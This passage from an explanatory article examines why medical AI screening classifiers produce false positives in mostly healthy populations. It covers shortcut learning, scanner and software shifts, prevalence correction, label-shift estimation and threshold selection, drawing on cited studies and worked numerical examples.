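To see what the network relied on, the team computed saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the left-right markers, the edges of the image or the patient's shoulders. The team then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This raised the negative X-ray's predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive one's by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280. Almost none of 1,000 random swaps of patches of the same size had as much effect. A marker alone can therefore turn a negative result into a positive one, though these figures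 come from one pair of images and the typical effect may be smaller.

A network can perform well on data from a new hospital and still rely on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, in images from hospitals they had not trained on. If infected patients are more often men at both the training hospital and the new one, a network can use sex as a shortcut at both. The team concluded that only a minority of their network's performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

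The most direct check would have used uninfected patients X-rayed in the same departments and months as the infected ones, but the positive images in both data sets came from collections that supplied no negatives. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* instead uses networks that respond to a single property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast, to check whether that property alone separates positives from negatives. Sharpness and contrast each did so in COVIDx, which was assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Finding no such separation rules out only the properties tested, so the images could still differ in markers or posture.

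### COVID-19 in recorded speech

People who enter a study by different routes can differ as much as images from different hospitals. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) recorded 67,842 people in England coughing, breathing out sharply and reading a sentence aloud. Of these, 23,514 had tested positive for COVID-19. Some participants came from the national testing service, which most people used because they had symptoms. Others came from a survey that invited a random sample of the population, and this route supplied a larger share of uninfected people.

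Infection and symptoms were therefore much more strongly correlated in the study than in the country. The correlation was 0.66 among participants, compared with 0.15 in a random sample of a population with 2 percent infected. A network could score well just by recognizing people who sounded ill.

Coppock and colleagues measured this with a matched test set. For each infected person, they included an uninfected person of the same sex and age group who had entered the study by the same route and reported the same symptoms. This left 907 people in each group.

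| Test set | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.846 | 0.838 to 0.854 |
| Matched infected and uninfected people | 0.619 | 0.594 to 0.644 |

Matching the people in the training set as well raised the second figure only to 0.635. Part of what remained may come from differences the team had not measured, such as background noise or unreported symptoms, but their checks on this were inconclusive.

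Matching also removes some real signal, because COVID-19 does cause coughs, so the AUROC of 0.846 is not entirely an artefact. But people can report a cough themselves. One test set was built to resemble the general population, with symptoms in 65 percent of infected and 20 percent of uninfected people. On that set, a simple model using reported symptoms, age, sex and similar facts had an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for the audio network. Combining them gave 0.787. On the recordings that Han and colleagues had collected for *Sounds of COVID-19*, the symptom model reached 0.81 and Han's own network 0.66.

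In a screening programme, a network that recognizes coughs would flag uninfected people with colds, so its false-positive rate would depend on how common other illnesses that cause coughs were at the time. Among people without symptoms, it could use only the weak remaining signal.

### When the scanner changes

A network that has learned to recognize the disease can still produce more false positives after an acquisition shift, a change in how a machine records the same body. Even a small shift matters in screening because the threshold lies in the upper tail of healthy people's scores.

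Suppose healthy people's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ill people's scores follow the same curve but with a mean of 2.93. A threshold of 1.645 then gives the hypothetical test's sensitivity of 90 percent and specificity of 95 percent. Now suppose a new scanner adds the same amount to everyone's score. The table shows the effect on 10,000 people, 50 of whom are ill.

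| Shift in standard deviations | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | False positives | True positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.6% | 78.3% | 159 | 39 | 19.7% |
| 0 | 5.0% | 90.0% | 498 | 45 | 8.3% |
| +0.25 | 8.2% | 93.7% | 811 | 47 | 5.5% |
| +0.5 | 12.6% | 96.3% | 1,255 | 48 | 3.7% |
| +1 | 26.0% | 98.9% | 2,582 | 49 | 1.9% |

With a shift of half a standard deviation, the classifier finds three more cases and produces 757 more false positives. The AUROC is 0.98 in every row because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order. The relative increase in the false-positive rate is larger at stricter thresholds. The same shift multiplies a rate of 5 percent by 2.5, 1 percent by 3.4 and 0.1 percent by almost 5.

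*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* evaluated Mia, a commercial program, on 55,916 past breast-screening examinations from north-east Scotland, taken on five X-ray machines of the same model. Mia had an AUROC of 0.95, but at the manufacturer's preset threshold it would have recalled 47.7 percent of the women, compared with the 5.0 percent the service actually recalled. Screening had found no cancer in more than 26,000 of the women Mia would have recalled.

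Even with a threshold chosen for the site, the share of women flagged jumped at a different time on each of four machines. The jumps coincided with an update of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8, while Mia stayed the same.

| Monthly recall rate | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

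Because the dates differ, a change in the women invited is unlikely to have caused the jumps, and the human readers' specificity hardly changed. In the bell-curve example, raising the false-positive rate from 10 to 30 percent would take a shift of about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

These machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions, but Mia's maker had calibrated the program on an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia. A different program also had trouble with this change of model. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google system, tested on 115,973 women in England, recalled 6.3 percent of those examined on the Lorad Selenia and 10.9 percent of those examined on the Dimensions.

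Kelly and colleagues then ran the system in the background at two London services, with a threshold based on images from about 2016. In the first weeks, it would have recalled 11.3 and 12.3 percent of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 percent. Its AUROC was 0.98, the same as on the older images. The team attributed the change partly to newer machines and partly to differences in the women screened and in how the readers worked.

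A shift can also lower scores. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran another commercial program on 22,673 Swiss screening mammograms, using the same threshold for all machines.

| Machine | Median score | Program's sensitivity | Program's specificity | Radiologists' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 90.5% | 76.9% | 97.6% |
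| GE | 8 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 97.6% |
| Philips | 3 | 65.7% | 95.4% | 96.9% |

The program had the lowest false-positive rate on images from the Philips machine, but it also missed a third of the cancers on them. Differences between the women do not seem to explain this, because average scores were still about 10 points lower on the Philips machine after adjustment for age, breast density and other factors. A service that replaced its Philips machine with the Siemens one and kept the same threshold could expect its false-positive rate to rise from about 5 to 23 percent.

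Resetting the threshold for each machine can correct much of such a shift, but only if the program's scores still separate ill from healthy people on that machine's images. With a threshold set for Philips images, the program found only 77 percent of the cancers on them, at a specificity of 92 percent. The sensitivity estimate rests on 35 cancers, so the true value could be anywhere from 60 to 90 percent.

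In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) simulated a software update that only made mammograms sharper, and the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed abruptly. With a threshold chosen on one manufacturer's images, switching to another's reduced the sum of sensitivity and specificity to 1.30, where a random test scores 1. Realigning the scores with those from the first manufacturer raised the sum to 1.65, so most of the loss came from the position of the threshold.

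### Movement and the ECG

With wearable recorders, recording conditions can change from one minute to the next. Interval-based networks detect atrial fibrillation from irregular gaps between heartbeats. When the wearer moves, the electrodes shift on the skin, and the software that marks the beats may miss a beat or mark a spike of noise as one. Either error makes a regular heartbeat look irregular.

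*Deepaware*, by Kumar and colleagues, notes that such networks do well on the standard databases but have much higher false-positive rates in daily life. In recordings from 17 heart patients, Kumar traced 62 percent of the short, non-trivial false positives to changes in posture or activity or to sudden movements. This mechanism doesn't depend on heart disease, and it may help explain why the false-positive rate varied so much among Kumar's ten healthy volunteers. A fitter, more active population could have more false alarms than the patients used to develop a detector.

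### Healthy people the network has rarely seen

Healthy bodies differ with age, sex and ancestry, and a network trained on few healthy people from one group may treat that group's normal features as signs of disease. A network can also use age or sex as a shortcut for predicting disease. If the ill people in the training data are mostly over 60 and the healthy ones mostly under 40, signs of ageing predict the disease in that data, and the network will tend to give healthy older people high scores.

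Overall specificity easily hides a high false-positive rate in a small group. Suppose 5 percent of the healthy people tested belong to a group with a false-positive rate of 15 percent, and the rate for everyone else is 5 percent. The overall rate is then 5.5 percent.

Kelly and colleagues found no systematic disparities by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density, although their system somewhat overestimated the risk for Asian women and for women aged 50 to 59, mostly at thresholds outside the range they used. But they counted specificity as acceptable if it was no more than 5 percentage points below the first reader's. The first reader wrongly recalled 4.8 percent of women overall, so a group with nearly twice that rate could still have passed. They warn that a small drop in specificity can mean a large relative increase in false positives.

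Derek Nguyen of Duke University says in Healthcare in Europe that few demographically diverse databases exist for training such programs, and that the FDA does not require diverse data sets for validation. Checking false positives by group is still fairly inexpensive because healthy people are easy to find. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 points takes 10,000 to 15,000 examinations per group. Measuring a false-positive rate of about 5 percent to within 1.4 points takes 1,000 healthy people.

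### Do more varied data help?

The obvious remedy is to train on healthy people from many sources. Kleppe and colleagues tested whether variety helps, using a network that predicts survival from microscope images of bowel cancer. They trained one version on 979 patients from four patient groups and another on 979 patients from only one of those groups, with the same number of deaths in each set. The version trained on a single group did worse on outside patients. Randomly changing the colours of the training images partly made up for having fewer patients. With four times the original amount of colour distortion, training on 979 patients worked about as well as training on all 2,473 had, but even stronger distortion made the results worse.

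Recent mammography results show that a program trained on varied data can still have trouble with some machines. According to its manufacturer, the program that Blum and colleagues tested was trained on about 6 million images from more than 100 sites. Most of these images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, and the program's problems arose on Philips machines. Google's system was also trained on data from many countries and manufacturers, yet its recall rate rose on the newer Hologic model. A large training set protects only against the kinds of variation it contains, and manufacturers will keep releasing equipment that it doesn't cover.

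More data also doesn't help if source and disease stay linked, a point *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* makes about shortcut learning in general. Some training methods penalize a network for using features that reveal the source, but when every positive comes from one source and every negative from another, removing those features also removes the signs of disease. Joseph Janizek, one of DeGrave's co-authors, told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that such techniques "don't work" when the association is perfect. Adding healthy people from the cases' own hospital breaks the association, so they are as valuable in training as in testing.

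Teams can also collect hard negatives, which are healthy examples that the network wrongly flags, and retrain the network on them. This targets the errors that matter in screening, but it's risky when "healthy" only means that nobody has diagnosed a disease. Some of the flagged people may be ill, and labelling them as negatives would train the network to miss early disease. A team would need to examine these people before retraining.

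### Input checks and anomaly detection

An input check rejects poor recordings before the classifier scores them. For example, Ben-Moshe and colleagues ran two beat-finding programs on each 30-second stretch of ECG and excluded it from their training data if the programs agreed on fewer than 80 percent of the beats. A check like this can catch noise from movement, but it probably would not have caught the Scottish software update, after which the images still looked normal to experienced readers.

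Rejected recordings also need follow-up. Suppose a classifier flags 5 percent of 10,000 healthy people. If a check first rejects recordings from 1,000 of them and the classifier then flags 3 percent of the rest, the false-positive rate appears to fall to 3 percent, but the number of people who need a repeat test or a human reader rises from 500 to 1,270.

Anomaly detection, also called one-class classification, trains a model on healthy data alone. One common design is a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Because the network was trained only on healthy images, it should rebuild a tumour badly, and the size of the error is the score. With no cases in the training data, the network can't learn to separate cases from controls by the hospital their images came from.

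But the score measures how unusual an image is, and an image can be unusual for reasons that have nothing to do with disease. A simple invented detector shows how serious this is. It measures 100 independent features of each image, expresses each as a number of standard deviations *z* from the healthy average, and adds up the squares:

Score = *z*₁² + *z*₂² + … + *z*₁₀₀².

A threshold of 124.3 flags 5 percent of healthy people on the original scanner. Suppose an early tumour changes five of the 100 features by two standard deviations each, and a new scanner changes all 100 by half a standard deviation each.

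| Person | Chance of a positive result |
|---|---|
| Healthy, original scanner | 5% |
| Early tumour, original scanner | 38% |
| Healthy, new scanner | 50% |

The detector is more likely to flag a healthy person on the new scanner than a person with a tumour on the old one, because the many small differences caused by the scanner add up to more than the few large ones caused by the tumour. Real detectors are more sophisticated, but any method that treats all departures from the training data alike has this weakness. The RARE25 competition could have compared such detectors directly with ordinary classifiers under screening conditions, but no team entered one.

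Sensitivity to unfamiliar images is more useful for checking inputs. An anomaly detector could check images before they reach an ordinary classifier and hold back those from an unknown scanner until the service has measured the false-positive rate on healthy people examined with that scanner.

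## Can a threshold chosen on patients be used on healthy people?

A threshold chosen on patients can be wrong for healthy people even when the scanner stays the same. If only prevalence is lower, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but a person who scores just above the threshold is much less likely to be ill. If the mix of people also changes, sensitivity and specificity change too. A health service can correct the scores for the new prevalence or choose a new threshold from the scores of healthy people.

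### What calibration means

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often the disease occurs. For example, about 20 percent of the people who score about 0.20 should be ill. *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* checks this by sorting people into ten groups by score and comparing the scores in each group with the share who are ill.

A drop in prevalence makes a calibrated classifier overestimate the risk of illness. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 ill and 1,000 healthy people, and a network gives a score of about 0.90 to 90 of the ill people and 10 of the healthy ones. That score is well calibrated, because 90 of the 100 people who received it are ill. The same network then screens 100,000 people, of whom 1 percent are ill, and nothing else changes. It gives the score to 9 percent of the 1,000 ill people, which is 90, and to 1 percent of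 the 99,000 healthy people, which is 990. Only 90 of these 1,080 people are ill, so a person who scores 0.90 now has an 8.3 percent probability of being ill.

### Correcting scores for a new prevalence

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer without counting people. An image multiplies the odds of disease by a likelihood ratio, which says how much more common such images are among ill people than among healthy ones. Under prevalence shift in the strict sense, this ratio stays the same and only the starting odds change. Let *p*₀ be the score of a network trained at prevalence *π*₀, and *p* the correct probability at the new prevalence *π*. Then

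log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = log(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)) + log(*π* / (1 − *π*)) − log(*π*₀ / (1 − *π*₀)).

Correcting for a new prevalence shifts the log odds of every score by the same amount, the difference between the log odds of the new and old prevalence. If prevalence falls from 50 to 1 percent, the shift is −4.60 (in natural logarithms). A score of 0.90 then goes from log odds of 2.20 to −2.40, a probability of 0.083. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction for any number of classes. Their example is a case-control study in which half the participants are ill.

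| Score from a network trained at 50% prevalence | Corrected for 10% | Corrected for 1% | Corrected for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The correction keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't make the network better at separating ill from healthy people. It changes decisions only by moving the threshold. At 1 percent prevalence, a threshold of 0.5 on the corrected scale is the same as 0.99 on the old one.

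The bell-curve example used for scanner shifts shows how much this matters. In that example, ill people's scores averaged 2.93 standard deviations above healthy people's. Suppose a network converts these scores into probabilities that are correct at 50 percent prevalence, and a programme uses it on 10,000 people, 100 of whom are ill.

| Threshold | Same threshold on the old scale | Cases found | False positives |
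|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, uncorrected | 0.50 | 93 | 708 |
| 0.1, corrected | 0.92 | 74 | 111 |
| 0.5, corrected | 0.99 | 46 | 12 |

With a corrected threshold of 0.5, most positive results are right, but the programme misses more than half the cases. A correct probability is useful only if the threshold takes into account the consequences of false positives and missed cases, and a threshold of 0.5 rarely does so in screening.

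The correction also magnifies errors in scores close to 1. If a network gives a score of 0.99 to people whose real probability was 0.97 at the old prevalence, the corrected probability at 1 percent prevalence will be 0.50 when it should be 0.25. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated straight after training, so a team should fix the calibration before or together with the correction.

### Thirty image-classification tasks

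Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested such corrections on 30 public medical data sets, including X-rays, brain scans, endoscopy images and photographs of the retina. They trained a network for each task and measured its performance on a test set with equal class sizes. They then drew more test sets in which the largest class was 1 to 10 times the size of the smallest.

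Calibration generally worsened as the class sizes became more unequal. Temperature scaling, the most popular remedy, did not solve the problem. It divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, which makes all the scores more or less extreme. In a two-class task, this leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, because its log odds are zero. But if prevalence falls from 50 to 1 percent, that score should become 0.01.

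Godau and colleagues therefore used affine scaling, which divides the outputs and then adds a constant for each class. They found these numbers by weighting each example by its class's expected share of the new population divided by that class's share of the calibration data. This kept the calibration error close to zero over the whole range, even when they deliberately added small errors to the expected prevalences. The method needs no labelled data from the new population.

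Correcting the scores reduced errors by 25 percent on average across the 24 two-class tasks (measured as expected cost, with all errors weighted equally). The team also tried keeping the threshold that worked best on the balanced test set, but such thresholds did not carry over to other class proportions.

Few researchers make this correction. Godau and colleagues examined 53 papers from January 2020 to early March 2023 that used the same data sets. Only one explicitly mentioned recalibration, and about three-quarters did not report how they turned scores into decisions.

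The experiments stopped at 10 healthy people for every ill one, a prevalence of 9 percent, whereas screening at a prevalence of 0.5 percent involves 199 healthy people for every ill one. The formula still applies there, but its result depends on the few healthy people with very high scores. In a balanced calibration set, 200 people who score about 0.99 should include only about two healthy ones. One more would cut the estimated odds of disease at that score by about a third, and one fewer would double them. A team correcting for screening therefore needs many more healthy people in its calibration data than a balanced set provides.

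### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

The correction requires the new prevalence, which a programme may not know. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1 percent of patients had the disease. It flags about 0.1 percent of patients for months, then 5 percent in January. The share flagged is evidence of the real rate, even though nobody has labelled the January X-rays.

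If *r* is the share flagged, then *r* = *πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*, where *s* is the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. Solving for the prevalence gives

*π* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. Lipton and colleagues extended it to many classes and proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the samples grow, even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated. The proof requires that each class look the same as before and that the classifier do better or worse than chance, because *s* − *f* is zero at chance.

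The prevalence estimate is much less precise for a rare disease. At a prevalence of 0.5 percent, the hypothetical test, with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, flags 5.425 percent of people. The formula converts this share back to a prevalence of 0.5 percent. But with 10,000 people, chance variation in the share flagged gives a 95 percent interval from just below 0 to 1.0 percent, so the data could not show whether anyone in the programme was ill.

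Uncertainty about the false-positive rate widens the interval further. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, applied the formula to 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom had a positive rapid test for HIV. The formula lowered the prevalence estimate from 5.3 percent to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The specificity was estimated from only 32 women without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) found a similar problem in a COVID-19 survey in Santa Clara County, California, where 1.5 percent of people tested positive and the false-positive rate in validation was 0.5 percent. Once the analysis allowed for uncertainty in both figures, the probability distribution for the prevalence had a second peak at zero.

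Saerens and colleagues proposed a different method, which uses the scores themselves instead of just counting positives. It is an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm and repeats two steps:

1. Correct everyone's score, using the current estimate of the prevalence (at first, the prevalence in the training data).
2. Average the corrected probabilities and take the result as the new estimate.

The EM procedure stops when its estimate of prevalence no longer changes. In tests on artificial data, a network trained at 50 percent prevalence scored sets of 1,000 examples. When the true prevalence was 10 percent, the EM estimate averaged 14.7 percent and the estimate from counting positives averaged 18.1 percent. On three medical data sets with a true prevalence of 20 percent, the EM estimates ranged from 18.0 to 24.8 percent. Correcting the scores with these estimates still improved accuracy,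 from 67 to 76 percent on the diabetes data.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes these two approaches as still dominant. It proposes a third method that consistently beat EM on two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects. Neither collection involves a rare disease. An error of four or five percentage points is tolerable when prevalence is 10 or 20 percent, but would make an estimate useless when it is 0.5 percent.

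### When more than prevalence changes

All these methods attribute a change in the scores to prevalence. If healthy people in the programme have fewer other illnesses than the patients did, or a new scanner raises everyone's score, the prevalence estimate will be wrong.

The classifier in the earlier example, which confuses mimics with the disease, had a sensitivity of 88 percent and a specificity of 84 percent in the clinic. The screening programme had fewer people with mimics, and the classifier flagged 3.7 percent of participants there. With the clinic's sensitivity and specificity, the formula gives a prevalence of −17 percent. Edwards and colleagues explain that an estimate below 0 or above 100 percent means the assumed sensitivity and specificity can't both be right for the people tested.

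A plausible estimate can be just as wrong. If a new scanner raises all scores by half a standard deviation, the hypothetical test flags 13 percent of people instead of 5.4 percent. The formula then gives a prevalence of 9.4 percent, although the true figure is still 0.5 percent. A program that corrected its scores automatically would treat the scanner's effect as a rise in prevalence and increase everyone's odds of disease about twentyfold, adding to the false positives.

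Automatic corrections for new equipment can fail when prevalence changes too. Roschewitz and colleagues assume that prevalence stays roughly the same, and warn against using their method when the cause of a shift is unknown. *RLSbench* (2023) studies shifts in which prevalence changes freely but the appearance of each class changes only slightly. In screening, prevalence and appearance can both change a lot at once.

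A disease register, an earlier survey or a random sample tested with the reference standard is a safer source for the prevalence. Godau and colleagues allow for such outside estimates and recommend checking the corrected classifier on real data from the new setting.

### Setting a threshold on healthy people

A programme can set a threshold without estimating prevalence by choosing an acceptable false-positive rate. It runs the finished network on healthy people examined with its own equipment and sets the threshold so that the chosen share of them score above it. With a target of 1 percent and 1,000 healthy people, ten would score above the threshold. The scores don't need to be calibrated, and the threshold already accounts for the new scanner and the new mix of healthy people.

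But the threshold depends on only ten scores, and a different 1,000 people would have given a different threshold. The true false-positive rate at a threshold chosen this way will typically be between 0.55 and 1.8 percent, and it exceeds the target about 58 percent of the time. In a simulation reported in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) chose thresholds for a 5 percent target on 1,000 data sets. Only about half of the thresholds met the target, and cross-validation did not help.

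They solve this by choosing a stricter threshold with a known chance of failure. Sort the scores of *n* healthy people from lowest to highest and use the *k*th score as the threshold. If *α* is the highest acceptable false-positive rate, the chance that the true rate exceeds it is at most

C(*n*, *k*) × (1 − *α*)^*k* × *α*^(*n* − *k*) + … + C(*n*, *n*) × (1 − *α*)^*n*,

with one term for each whole number from *k* to *n*. The team takes the smallest *k* for which this sum is below a chosen limit, such as 5 percent. The guarantee holds for any classifier and any distribution of scores, provided the healthy people are independent of one another, come from the same population as those the programme will test, and were not in the training data.

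The next table applies the method to a target of 1 percent with 95 percent assurance. The last column uses the bell-curve example, in which a threshold with a false-positive rate of exactly 1 percent has a sensitivity of 73 percent.

| Healthy people | Scores allowed above the threshold | Average true false-positive rate | Sensitivity at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 64% |
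| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 70% |

The method needs at least 299 healthy people to guarantee a false-positive rate of 1 percent or less. A larger healthy-only data set allows a less strict threshold, which can help a programme find more cases without exceeding its limit on false positives.

The sensitivities in the table are known only because the example specifies how ill people score. In practice, sensitivity can't be measured from healthy people's scores, as Pugh, Fosdick and colleagues (2024) found with two COVID-19 antibody tests in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*. They used 445 blood samples without antibodies to set thresholds and 245 samples with antibodies to measure sensitivity.

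| Target specificity | Sensitivity, spike-protein test | Sensitivity, receptor-binding-domain test |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 99% |
| 99.5% | 28% | 87% |

Both tests look useful at the lower target, but at the higher one the first misses almost three-quarters of the positive samples.

Pugh and colleagues also compared ways of finding the threshold. At a specificity of 99.5 percent, only about two of 445 samples score above the threshold. One common shortcut assumes that the healthy results follow a bell curve. For the spike-protein test, this shortcut gave a specificity of about 97 percent, which meant roughly six times as many false positives as intended. In simulations, a curve fitted only to the highest 5 or 10 percent of the healthy results had the least bias at the 99.5 percent target. At 95 percent, counting down from the highest score worked well.

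A screening programme can also monitor the share of all participants it flags, since nearly everyone is healthy. Kelly and colleagues did this in London, where their mammography system at first recalled far more women than the human readers. Cancer outcomes were not yet available, so they reset the thresholds using recall rates, aiming to stay within 2 percentage points of the first reader. The reader's rate was 4.7 percent at both services. The system's rate fell from 11.3 to 6.7 percent at one service, but only from 12.3 to 10 percent at the other. Recall rates varied considerably from week to week, so two weeks of data were a weak basis for a new threshold.

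### One threshold in Nepal and Cameroon

Qin, Sander and colleagues (2019), in *Using artificial intelligence to read chest radiographs for tuberculosis detection*, compared how the same threshold performed at two sites. They ran three programs on X-rays from 515 outpatients in Nepal and 681 in Cameroon, all of whom had a genetic test for tuberculosis. Tuberculosis prevalence was 18.3 percent in Nepal and 2.2 percent in Cameroon.

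At a threshold of 63 on its scale of 0 to 100, the program CAD4TB had a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 69 percent in Nepal. In Cameroon, the same threshold produced far fewer false positives (93 percent specificity) but missed a third of the cases (67 percent sensitivity). All three programs needed lower thresholds in Cameroon to come as close as possible to 95 percent sensitivity.

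| Program | Threshold in Nepal | Specificity in Nepal | Threshold in Cameroon | Specificity in Cameroon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB | 63 | 69% | 48 | 70% |
| Lunit INSIGHT | 0.80 | 66% | 0.55 | 88% |
| qXR | 0.52 | 67% | 0.25 | 78% |

A difference in prevalence alone can't explain why sensitivity and specificity differed between Nepal and Cameroon, because it would have left both unchanged. Among people without tuberculosis, 18 percent in Nepal had had it before, compared with 3 percent in Cameroon, and old scars raise scores. The hospitals also used different makes of X-ray machine. A programme that wanted to keep its sensitivity would have done worse by correcting only for prevalence. Tuberculosis was rarer in Cameroon, so the correction would have raised the threshold above 63, and the programme would have missed even more cases.

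Sensitivity in Cameroon was 67 percent, but with only 15 cases, the interval runs from 38 to 88 percent. The specificity comes from 666 people, and its interval is narrower, at 91 to 95 percent. A small local study can therefore estimate the false-positive rate fairly well but give only a rough idea of how many cases the programme will miss. Everyone in the study had symptoms or attended a clinic, so neither site shows how the threshold would perform among people who feel well.

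Qin and colleagues conclude that each programme should run its own pilot. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, WHO likewise recommends choosing a sensitivity target and then setting the threshold on local data. *Beyond overall accuracy* lists the software version among the things that can change performance, so an update may require a new pilot.

*Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* sets out a procedure for choosing a threshold at a new site. The team freezes the network and the image processing, then collects two groups with no patients or slides in common. It uses one group to recalibrate the scores and choose the threshold, and the other to test the threshold once. Choosing and testing a threshold on the same people would make the threshold look better than it is.

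A new threshold can't fix a network that no longer separates ill people from healthy ones. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* tested heart-sound networks on recordings from other sources. On one varied collection, in which 20.5 percent of recordings were abnormal, the best network had an average precision of only 0.41, and resetting the threshold made very little difference.

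### How many false positives is one case worth?

A target such as 95 percent sensitivity or 1 percent false positives leaves open why that figure is the right one. Expected cost makes the reasons explicit. If missing a case costs *c*₁ and a false positive costs *c*₂, the expected cost per person screened is

*c*₁ × *π*(1 − *s*) + *c*₂ × (1 − *π*)*f*.

For a person whose corrected probability of disease is *p*, a negative result has an expected harm of *p* × *c*₁ and a positive result (1 − *p*) × *c*₂, where *c*₁ is the harm of a missed case and *c*₂ the harm of a false positive. A positive result therefore has less expected harm when *p* is above *c*₂ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂). The best threshold is 2 percent if a missed case is as bad as 49 false positives, and 50 percent if the two errors are equally bad. Equal weighting suits few screening programmes. In the combined data from Nepal and Cameroon,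 CAD4TB found only 47 percent of cases at the threshold that produced the fewest errors.

Net benefit, the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives, leads to the same choice. Dividing expected cost by *c*₁ and rearranging gives

*π* − (*πs* − (*c*₂ / *c*₁) × (1 − *π*)*f*),

and the part in the outer brackets is the net benefit per person. Since the prevalence is fixed, the threshold with the lowest expected cost always has the highest net benefit.

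In the Ugandan tuberculosis programme, Sung and colleagues estimated that qXR had a sensitivity of 75.0 percent and a specificity of 96.1 percent at a threshold of 0.65. The figures were 79.1 and 94.8 percent at 0.5, and 89.9 and 83.6 percent at 0.1. The table applies these estimates to 10,000 people with a prevalence of 0.8 percent, about the same as in the programme. A false positive here means a sputum test for someone without tuberculosis.

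| Policy | Cases found | False positives | Net benefit if a case is worth 9 false positives | …49 false positives | …199 false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test nobody's sputum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.65 | 60 | 387 | **17** | 52 | 58 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 63 | 516 | 6 | **53** | 61 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 72 | 1,627 | −109 | 39 | **64** |
| Test everybody's sputum | 80 | 9,920 | −1,022 | −122 | 30 |

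If finding one case justifies 49 unnecessary sputum tests, 0.5 is the best of the three thresholds, though 0.65 is almost as good. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 finds about nine more cases but adds 1,111 false positives, or 129 for each extra case. This is worthwhile only if finding one case justifies more than 129 unnecessary tests. A programme with enough tests might reasonably choose 0.1, because a sputum test is cheap and harmless and an untreated person can infect others, but not if the follow-up were a lung biopsy.

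The sensitivities depend on the assumed number of cases among people who scored below 0.1, but all three thresholds miss these cases, so the assumption has almost no effect on which threshold is best.

A fixed sensitivity target also implicitly sets how many false positives a programme will accept to find one more case. Sung and colleagues note that a threshold near 0.1 could meet WHO's minimum goal of 90 percent sensitivity. A programme that chose 0.1 over 0.5 to meet that goal would accept at least 129 false positives per extra case.

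Some services decide how many follow-up tests they can provide, then flag that many people, starting with the highest scores. *Predicting HIV viral non-suppression in Uganda* takes this approach with HIV patients whose treatment may be failing. By flagging 5 percent of patients, a clinic would reach more than 30 percent of those with uncontrolled virus.

When tests are limited, a single threshold for everyone may not be the best way to use them. Sung and colleagues grouped people by age and sex and looked for the qXR score at which about 2 percent of people in each group had tuberculosis. The score was 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women aged 40 or over. These women had less tuberculosis and, because of their age, more harmless abnormalities. Separate thresholds for each group raised sensitivity from 75.0 to 76.9 percent at the same specificity.

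## What have studies in mostly healthy populations found?

In mostly healthy populations, some classifiers have matched or beaten the specificity they had in earlier tests, and others have flagged about twice as many healthy people as expected. Specificity alone doesn't show how much work a screening service would face, because prevalence in these studies ranges from about 0.02 to 4 percent. A more practical figure is the number of false positives for each true positive, which is

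(1 − *π*) / *π* × *f* / *s*.

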